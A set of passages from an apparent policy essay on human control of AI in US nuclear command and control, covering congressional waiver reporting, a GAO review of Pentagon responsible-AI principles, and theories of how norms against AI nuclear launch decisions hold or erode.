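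Congress can make a directive harder to evade without writing the policy itself. One law, summarised by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days of waiving the directive's requirements, and to explain why and for how long. But the law covers only what the directive requires. If a revision dropped the requirement for senior review, officials could skip that review without a waiver, and this law would not make them report it. Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, wants Congress to put the revised rules themselves into law.

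Principles set out in memos are weaker still. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six principles for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review of whether projects follow them, released on 14 October by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, but four officials said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, said the principles were in a memo and not a department instruction.

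Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and nothing suggests that any was nuclear. The staffing figures may be more telling, because a rule can remain in force without the staff to apply it. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office responsible for these principles had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026, and KJZZ adds that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

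Joint statements have no legal force and so seem fragile, but neither side can remove one from the public record. A Chinese leader who wanted to abandon the Lima sentence would have to contradict it in public or ignore it in secret. Ignoring it in secret is so easy that the sentence's survival is weak evidence of compliance.

Habits, by contrast, survive elections well but can end when equipment changes. Missile crews kept checking orders in pairs under every president, and a White House memorandum does not change what they have already practised. But if a new console shows crews a single verified result instead of two codes to compare, the second person may still be in the room with nothing left to check.

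### How well each theory fits

Finnemore and Sikkink explain the early years well. A few officials promoted the formula, two allies adopted it, and the United States then used its diplomats and a series of summits to recruit others. Whether a cascade followed is much less certain. Seven of the nine critical states have endorsed human control in some form, but none of the nine voted in December 2025 for the UN resolution asking nuclear powers to put it into practice. Most of these states have therefore accepted the formula in the form that demands least of them, as the theory predicts when conduct is secret.

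The removal of the written ban in NSPM-11 does not clearly show whether the United States has internalised the norm. Officials may have dropped the ban because they took it for granted that a human decides, or they may have cared so little about it that they did not notice it was gone. Their response when challenged is better evidence. When asked about the policy in February 2026, the Pentagon immediately reaffirmed that humans would decide on nuclear use, and the broader promise was repeated in the treaty report in spring. This suggests that the rule about the decision itself is fairly secure.

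The reaction outside government, however, suggests that the norm is not strong. Deleting a strong norm from a government's own rules should provoke protest, even if nobody has violated it. Gallego did not ask about the nuclear ban, and neither Nguyen nor Horowitz discussed it in their assessments of the memorandum. Other critics may have done so, but the deletion caused no public outcry comparable to the one over Anthropic's contract.

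The best evidence for Tannenwald's theory is the puzzled reaction of Pentagon officials to McGuire's proposal in 2021. A taboo may have kept the forbidden act so far from their minds that a rule against it seemed odd. But McGuire based his own argument for the rule on a calculation, telling ChinaTalk that removing humans would add substantial risk for minimal benefit. A state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike could calculate differently, whereas a taboo would hold even if the benefits grew. Vaddi came closer to expressing a belief about what is proper, arguing that nuclear use is inherently a political decision and that a president's judgement cannot be reduced to analysis. One interview is limited evidence, and the minutes that would show how officials argue in private may stay classified for decades.

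The permissive effect is easier to find. McGuire supports a firm rule against AI making the decision to use nuclear weapons, but wants AI in nearly every other part of NC3. Congress recommended safeguards and praised AI's uses in the same section. This may be sensible policy, but a citizen who hears that humans will always make the final decision has less reason to ask whether a person or an AI assessed the warning of an attack.

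Conventional warfare provides good evidence for Bode and Huelss's argument. Under the new targeting doctrine, AI would initiate some actions while humans monitor it, yet officials still describe a human in the loop. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put eight AI companies' products on its classified networks. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that it also plans a network of AI agents to support commanders. Officers' and engineers' choices in these programmes could later become the standard for nuclear systems, because the same people and companies may work on both.

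Outsiders cannot check whether this has happened in NC3, because the public formula would look the same whether or not practice had drifted. The theory is also harder to apply to secret practice, since a norm has to be shared. States sell air defence systems abroad and use them in joint exercises, so armed forces learn from each other what counts as normal. But states do not export their nuclear command systems, so secret practice is more likely to produce separate habits in each country than one international norm. Russian and American officers could come to mean different things by "human control" without either side knowing.

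The next shift may be in how AI is used after the decision to strike, instead of before it. Vaddi imagined a president who approves a general strike option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and hit the targets without a separate approval for each. He said that no American nuclear delivery system has this autonomy today and that it might be possible in about 30 years. McGuire would be comfortable with a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, because they would bring little military advantage. Vaddi thinks Section 1638 requires more than the president's order, and that any commander who made a delegated decision would also have to be in the loop. A government that wanted such weapons could argue that the president's approval was the positive human action, and could deploy them without changing the wording of the US–China sentence.
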